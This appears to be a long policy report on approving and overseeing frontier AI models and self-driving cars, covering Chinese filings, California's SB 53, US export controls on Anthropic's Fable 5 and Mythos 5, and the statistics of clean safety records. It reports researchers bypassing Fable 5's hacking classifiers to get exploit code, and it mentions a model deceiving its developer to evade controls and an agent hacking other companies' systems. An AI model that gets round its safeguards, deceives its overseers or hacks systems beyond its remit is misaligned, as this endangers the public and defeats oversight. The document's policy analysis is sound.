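The 2024 document requires providers to organise another security assessment themselves after an important update or upgrade to the model. It does not define "important", so providers must judge which changes qualify, as carmakers judge whether an update affects type approval. The assessment follows the update, whereas a company following the EU Code must revise its model report before it releases a deliberate change.

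It is less clear which updates require a change to the filing. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one service's filing information, although more than 1,100 services were already on file and companies update such products frequently. Most updates evidently do not lead to a published change, though providers may report some privately. The announcement does not describe the one recorded change, so it may not have concerned the model.

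The published tables list each service, the company that filed it, its location and the filing date, but not test results. Apps must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on a product page. Users can therefore trace an app to a filed model, which is more than the EU currently offers. However, the number identifies the filing, not the software version. In September 2026, one phone-based service was listed only as "YOYO Claw", according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). Unless a company includes the version in the service's name, outsiders cannot tell whether the service now running is the one the company tested.

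Chinese regulators act against products already in use. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That figure covers violations in general, so it does not show how many products had failed to file or had changed after filing.

### California's published frameworks and model reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The original model in the table above, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would give its developer systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under SB 53. The Act places more duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

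A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to use or release them. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. No official approves the framework, but California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

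A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report gives the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to use any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes that legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it.

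SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so the developer of the model that learned to operate a computer unattended would have to decide whether the update qualified. If the developer decided that it did, it would have to publish a new report no later than the release; otherwise, it could release the update under the existing report. A draft federal bill would let the commerce secretary set criteria for substantial modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

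California cannot easily update the definitions in SB 53 by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general update certain definitions, but the final law only has the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature. This protects companies from sudden rule changes but leaves old definitions in place while the models change.

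Of the three schemes, SB 53 gives outsiders the best chance of matching an assessment to a model, because the report is public and has a release date. But the report describes the model as it was on that date. If the company later makes several changes that it considers insubstantial, it can keep the same name and report. The law does not require a public record of those versions, so a customer may not know how closely the current model resembles the one assessed at launch.

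### Incident reports and SB 53's first year

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models that have no transparency report.

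California's definition of an incident leaves gaps. The California State Assembly notes that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. For example, a developer's loss of control of a model counts under that category only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not fit either category, even though it would be an important warning.

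There is little public evidence about how the reporting has worked. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual anonymised reports until 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In early December 2026, outsiders therefore had no official count of incidents. They could not tell whether companies had reported few incidents because few had happened or because the definition excluded them.

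*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, described SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and lets the government check their claims. More than a year after it passed, Ziosi and colleagues still considered some basic questions open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They concluded that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

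Other states have copied the approach without waiting for results. New York has a similar law, and Illinois adopted one in 2026 that also requires independent audits. California's first annual report may provide some of the missing evidence, but it will be anonymised, so readers may be unable to connect an incident to a particular model, let alone to the version described in its transparency report.

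## Release decisions for individual frontier models in the United States

No US law requires a developer to get federal approval before it releases a frontier model. But in June 2026 the government imposed controls that took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days, and OpenAI restricted the launch of one of its own models at the government's request. The White House has since agreed on a review process with the largest developers and kept the terms secret. Critics call the result a licensing system, while the administration says it is voluntary.

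### The June order on voluntary review

Federal officials were already testing some models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave a Commerce Department agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. In May 2026 the department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

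After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, the White House sought more access to models before their release. A draft executive order in May would have let the government see models up to 90 days before their wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. President Trump called off the signing. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days.

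Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model and works with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get it early. Operators of power grids or hospitals, for example, could then use the model to find and fix their security holes before attackers can use it to find them.

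The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The government could therefore have a model for up to 30 days before the partners do. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have it before public release. It also does not specify what happens if officials object to what they find.

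Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and that the order does not invoke any.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests related to hacking and block the answer. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security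 Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

Officials then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed those safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everybody.

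Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied their evidence only verbally. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

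The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to an AI model was new in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department treated the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators think the department lacks that power.

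Six days after the letter, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to identify its legal authority and explain how it had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

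### How the controls ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to a second letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex was an approved list of customers rather than products. Organisations on the list could use the model without a licence, but Anthropic still needed a licence to serve any foreign person not on it.

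Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

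The public evidence makes it hard to tell whether the original danger justified the controls. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less to the outcome than the negotiations did. But Anthropic had a strong interest in presenting the risk as small, and the government does not appear to have published its own assessment.

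The permission that Anthropic received on 30 June resembles an individual authorisation with conditions. Spencer Fane lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret, so customers cannot judge how likely another shutdown is.

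### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, the company released the model first to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release it to everyone that day. OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

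On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. The request had delayed general access by 13 days. Neither side appears to have explained what officials learned in that time or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. There is also no sign of a legal order. Refusing might have had no consequences for OpenAI, but Anthropic's models were still under export controls when OpenAI agreed to the request.

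*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google shared a model with the government before release in July. By then, each of the three leading American developers had let officials examine an unreleased model.

### The framework the White House has not published

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said they met the deadline. On 4 August, officials held a meeting to go through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

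Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify, and restricts nothing about them once they are released.
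- During a review of up to 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

The tests are classified, so a developer outside the process cannot run them in advance to see whether its model would be covered. The identities of the trusted partners are also secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether any foreign government can be among them.

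Excluding open models makes the framework easier to run, because the government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the results in the Amazon report from Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public. Reviewing closed models therefore delays attackers only when they need capabilities that open models lack.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Test results from these versions are more likely to apply to the released model, but companies have less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

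Reports on the framework do not explain how it treats updates, and the order covers "new AI models" without defining when an updated model becomes a new one. The definition matters in cases like Fable 5, which Anthropic got back on the market by changing a classifier. Officials had in effect approved the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic has said it will keep adjusting the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. If it loosened the classifier too far, the public could again get the answers that had worried officials, even though the model's name and training had not changed.

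Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It has also promised to share any new safeguards it builds in response to serious misuse. A gradual loosening of an existing safeguard might fall under neither promise, although the secret commitments could cover it.

According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. There is no sign that the White House had published it by early December. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect.

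### Licensing or a voluntary review?

Critics on both left and right argue that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, predicted this when Trump signed the order and considered the prediction proved by the end of June. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same case. Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer, so no company can safely refuse a request. He also worries about favouritism, because the administration has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and could secretly give one political party's organisations early access to a new model.

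The administration says that participation is voluntary and that it does not approve private releases. The legal texts partly support this. A developer may release a new model without telling the federal government, and the order provides no penalty for doing so, whereas a true licensing system would make release unlawful until the government agreed. The export controls were imposed under a separate statute after Anthropic had released its models, so in law they were closer to a product recall than to a refusal of permission.

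When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials do not approve releases. During the 18 days of controls, Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to foreign users, and in practice this requirement kept the models from American users too.

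The complaint about missing criteria and reasons is well supported, as the government has published no threshold, test results or explanation of why GPT-5.6 could go on general sale on 9 July but not on 26 June. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation criteria before the August meeting.

Companies and their customers can still go to court, so the complaint about appeals is slightly too strong. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. But the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies, so a court may never examine the quality of the evidence. The controls have also ended, so there may be nothing left for a court to put right for the customer.

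The evidence for de facto licensing comes from two companies in a single month. The claim would be better tested if a developer declined a review or released a model over officials' objections, but no such case is publicly known. If the government did nothing in response, the review would look voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

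### Three ways to put release decisions into law

Members of Congress have proposed several bills to replace this improvised arrangement. The bills differ most on whether the burden of proof falls on the developer before release or on the government if it wants to stop the release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The programme would include classified testing and attempts by independent experts to make the models misbehave. Developers would have to hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine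 of at least $1 million a day.

As introduced, however, the bill would make evaluation compulsory, unlike the current framework, but would not make deployment depend on a good result. The government would have no clear power to keep a dangerous model off the market if its developer cooperated. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

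Anthropic's draft bill takes the other approach. The company had circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

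A court hearing would provide the published reasons and independent review that were missing in June. But it would be hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" when it depends on what a model's users decide to do. An official might be able to show that a model makes it much easier to attack a power grid, but not that anyone is about to try. Unlicensed evaluators could also vary in quality, and developers might prefer the more lenient ones.

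The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model itself, but only temporarily. Officials would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would apply whichever legal power the government used, including export controls, and would cover open models. The think tank describes two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan support in the House.

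The three approaches would have treated the Amazon report differently. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, government testers might have found the weakness before launch, but the bill would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing Fable 5. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would have stayed online while the government tried to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. The government would probably have failed, given the evidence that weaker models could do the same things. Under the think tank's outline, officials could have acted within hours, as they did, but would then have had to defend the decision publicly and let the restriction expire if they could not.

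Speed matters less if a model is dangerous only when its developer's customers use it, because the developer can switch off their access at any time. It matters much more if the developer is about to publish the weights, because no court order could recover every copy.

All these approaches also need a way to judge how serious a newly found weakness is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores a technique for getting round safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the technique in the Amazon report would score very low on the first criterion. A published scale like this would let the government and a developer assess a weakness by the same criteria, though it would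 not settle every disagreement.

### The case for approving frontier models before release

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation on a product and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. By this definition, the United States does not have approval regulation for AI. The June letter required a licence but did not specify any experiments for obtaining one, and the voluntary framework includes tests but no formal licence.

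*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) makes an influential case for stronger regulation. It identifies three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. Once a model is in use, preventing misuse is hard. Capabilities also spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore be too late to contain its cause. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty to register models and report on them, and powers to enforce compliance, which could include licensing.

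An approval requirement would also give companies a reason to produce evidence. A drug company runs expensive trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. An AI developer that can release a model without approval has less reason to look for problems that might delay the launch, and officials who object afterwards must gather their own evidence in a hurry.

### Four difficulties with an FDA for AI

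Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple copy of the FDA's system would suit frontier models badly, though they do not oppose approval regulation. One reason is that the product is hard to define. A pill's ingredients stay the same, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model but carry very different risks. Supporters of an FDA-style system can reply that the agency already handles changing software in medical devices, though each device has an intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

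Another difficulty is that nobody can list all the ways a frontier model might cause harm, let alone estimate how likely each one is. Researchers running a drug trial, by contrast, can estimate how often patients suffer a side effect. A regulator could still test for particular dangers, as the NSA's classified tests do for cyberattacks, but a pass would mean only that the model had not shown those dangers. Approval could do harm if the public took it as a general guarantee of safety.

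The risks can also spread beyond the product's users. A new drug mainly endangers the patients who take it, so a small trial limits the damage if the drug proves harmful. But a model can help one user attack millions of people, and a stolen copy can spread without limit. Some of the danger may arise inside the company before it applies for approval. Supporters can answer this by moving the decision earlier. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission before large training runs, though officials would then have to decide before there was a model to test.

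A limited launch like GPT-5.6's resembles an early drug trial only superficially, because vetted companies that want to defend their own systems are unlikely to use a model as a criminal would. Their experience can show whether the model helps defenders, but it is poor evidence about misuse.

The last mismatch is that a drug application has one sponsor that can answer for the evidence, while many organisations share responsibility for an AI system. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, a third may build it into a product, and a cloud provider may run it. Lawmakers could name a responsible company for each AI system, as Britain's 2024 Act does for self-driving cars, but that company may have no control over what others do with an open model.

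### Capacity, competition and free speech

Other critics doubt that governments could run a licensing system well. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, question whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Licensing needs agreed standards for what a safe model is and officials with the expertise to apply them, and both are scarce. If an agency relied on the leading developers for standards and expertise, those companies could shape the rules for their competitors.

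Supporters of licensing often reply that a high computing threshold would exempt small companies. This helps a university laboratory more than a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because the young company would have to pay for its first application just as it reached the frontier. The American experience also weakens the objection that licensing favours large companies, because informal review can favour them too. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the framework are large ones, and reports that a coalition from left and right wants the White House to publish it. A public licensing law would at least let newcomers read the requirements.

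A US licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting a model's open release, or access to it over the internet, would be an administrative prior restraint, an official barrier to speech before it happens. American courts are deeply suspicious of such restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court hearing must be brief, and a court must decide promptly.

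If courts applied those requirements to AI models, the June letter would look vulnerable, since it had no end date and the government did not have to go to court. Anthropic's draft bill would fit the requirements well, but a rule that every developer must prove its model safe before release would fit badly because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Courts have not settled whether to treat a model as speech in this way, and they might accept stricter rules where national security is at stake.

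Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from other forms of AI regulation and improve their testing methods before relying on approval. Supporters of earlier licensing can object that a government cannot safely learn by trial and error if the first serious error is a catastrophe. The current American process could have provided some of the needed experience at little risk, because officials have examined several of the most capable models before general release. But the tests are classified, the framework is unpublished and CAISI's public reports are paused, so independent researchers cannot check whether the reviews found real dangers or merely delayed the launches.

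## How much evidence is needed and how much survives an update

Publishing the American tests of frontier models would let outsiders check them, but even a long run of good results can prove very little. How much it proves depends on the kind of evidence, the number of trials, and whether people are still using the version the developer tested.

### What five kinds of evidence can prove

Conformity with a standard shows that a product met a stated requirement when it was tested. This is strong evidence of safety when the requirement directly limits the harm, as with limits on how hard a drone can hit a person. The evidence remains valid after any update that doesn't change the measured property. A drone's impact test, for example, is still valid after a navigation update, though it provides no evidence about how well the drone navigates.

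An audit of a developer's processes shows that the developer has sound procedures and follows them. Because the audit concerns the developer rather than the product, its findings remain valid after most updates but are weak evidence about any particular version.

A safety case can cover dangers that no standard mentions, but its argument is only as good as its weakest premise. If the safety case is well organised, a reviewer can see which premises still hold after an update and which need new evidence.

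Performance in use is the only one of the five that measures how often the system hurts people in real conditions, which is what regulators ultimately care about. But the data arrive late, and they describe the versions running at the time.

Capability tests show what a system can do under test conditions. If a car's software spots a pedestrian at 50 metres in a test, it has that ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because a system that fails a task today may manage it with better instructions or tools. This matters most for frontier models, because regulators often want to know that a model *cannot* do something. A developer can usually repeat these tests on a new version within days.

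| Field | What a list or type approval tends to accept | What an individual authorisation tends to add |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Conformity with standards and an audit of update procedures; the new UN rules on automated driving add a safety case | A safety case for the intended roads, test miles there, evidence about the operator, reports from service |
| Drones | The maker's declaration that it used an accepted test method | A risk assessment of the flights, evidence about crew and precautions, design checks for riskier operations |
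| Medical devices | Nothing extra for the FDA's informational list; proof of benefit to patients for a permanent place in Germany's directory | Tests of accuracy on patient data, sometimes a clinical trial |
| General-purpose models | In China, a test of the service's answers against fixed pass marks | In the American reviews, tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards |

A list entry serves many buyers, so it tends to rest on evidence that holds wherever they use the product. An individual authorisation can also rest on evidence about one company's staff or one city's streets. Data on performance in use seldom counts towards a first approval of either kind, because the product is usually not yet in use. Regulators mostly get this data later, by making reporting a condition of approval.

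### What a clean record proves

Developers often offer a record with no failures in it. To see what such a record proves, suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record of this length a one-in-20 event:

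(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

The limits given earlier for Utah's prescribing pilot, 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500, come from this rule. Each limit is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record, so the true rate may be far lower. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

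The assumptions behind the rule often fail in practice. A thousand trips down the same dry street provide less evidence about city driving than a thousand independent trials would. Attackers are a worse problem because they keep searching for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random. A clean record on ordinary requests therefore gives no useful bound on how well a model will resist them.

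### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, considered how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the rule gives:

*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

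A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance of about 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test, with only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance.

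Modest improvements take much longer to demonstrate. Suppose a car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers do. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths at the benchmark rate, and the car would cause about 44. Chance could easily move a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so the car would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles before the difference became convincing at the 95% level. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

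### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That nearly matches RAND's figure, but the two are not comparable because RAND's applies only to a record free of deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark. That benchmark is also a national average, so it is a poor standard for city streets.

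Waymo instead measures more common outcomes. It compares its cars with all human driving of passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It counts every crash in which somebody was hurt, regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo car.

On this measure, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% lower, with about three where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small count, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

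The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. An average can hide a weakness in one kind of situation, and an update may affect only one kind.

The injury comparison includes a correction for crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may be wrong for a particular city. If every injury crash had been reported, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

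Other limits are harder to quantify. The analysis does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and the cities it covers get almost no snow. It leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about the driving that California restricted in November. The comparison group also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating its average is a lower standard than matching the competent and careful driver in Britain's draft safety principles and the UN rules.

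*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers judged which of Waymo's crashes were serious enough for a police report and found that the rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. The miles date from 2021 to 2024, and Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study covered older software and measured a different outcome, so the gap between 68% and 82% does not show that the cars improved.

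Waymo's benchmark also shows that California's compulsory test miles can prove little. If a company drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury-crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

### What updates do to a pooled record

Waymo's analysis combines data from all the software and hardware versions the company has used without a driver. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions, and that researchers studying features such as automatic braking commonly pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has made roads safer so far, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the latest version needs to know how safe that version is.

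The pooled record is at least fairly recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so 37% of the miles in the record came from the first half of 2026. According to Waymo (2026), the total had passed 220 million by the end of March, when the reduction in injury crashes was also 82%.

That stability could hide a harmful update. If an update at the end of March had doubled the rate of injury crashes over the roughly 51 million miles driven in the next three months, the pooled reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Anyone looking for the effect of an update has to examine the miles driven after it separately. Waymo says it may be able to study shorter periods as its mileage grows.

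The problem is worse for rare events. Imagine a company whose cars have driven 270 million miles on three successive versions of their software without a death. If an update can change how safely the cars drive, miles on the older versions should count for less:

| Version | Miles without a death | Weight | Effective miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 million | 0.25 | 37.5 million |
| Second | 80 million | 0.5 | 40 million |
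| Third, now in use | 40 million | 1 | 40 million |
| Total | 270 million | | 117.5 million |

If every mile counts in full, the upper bound is 3/270 million, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and the company could say that its cars are probably no worse than human drivers. With the weights, the bound rises to about 2.6, more than twice the human rate. If only the third version's miles count, it rises to 7.5. The three bounds differ only because of what the company assumes about its updates, since the driving record is the same in each case.

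### How a developer could justify the weights

Weights like these follow from a limit on how much harm one update can do. Suppose nobody believes that any update could have more than doubled the death rate. If the third version's rate is *p*, the second's was at least *p*/2 and the first's at least *p*/4.

For small *p*, the probability of *n* clean miles is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. The probability of all three clean records is therefore at most *e* raised to the power −*p*(150/4 + 80/2 + 40), or −117.5*p*, with miles in millions. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives the same bound as before, about 2.6 deaths per 100 million miles. If an update could triple the rate, the weights would be one-ninth and one-third, the effective total would fall to about 83 million miles, and the bound would rise to 3.6.

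This narrows a vague dispute about old data to the question of how much worse the latest update could have made the cars. The answer may vary between dangers. A new map format might justify a weight close to 1. Retrained pedestrian detection would justify a lower weight for crashes with pedestrians, though perhaps not for the car's response to being hit from behind. If an update lets the cars use freeways for the first time, the old miles should have no weight as evidence about freeways.

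A regulator would need to agree the weights before seeing the results, because a company could otherwise choose weights that produced an acceptable bound. It would also have to watch for a company that counts its old clean miles in full but dismisses an old crash because the software has since changed. If the software has changed enough to make the crash irrelevant, many of the clean miles are probably irrelevant too.

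### Regression tests and simulation

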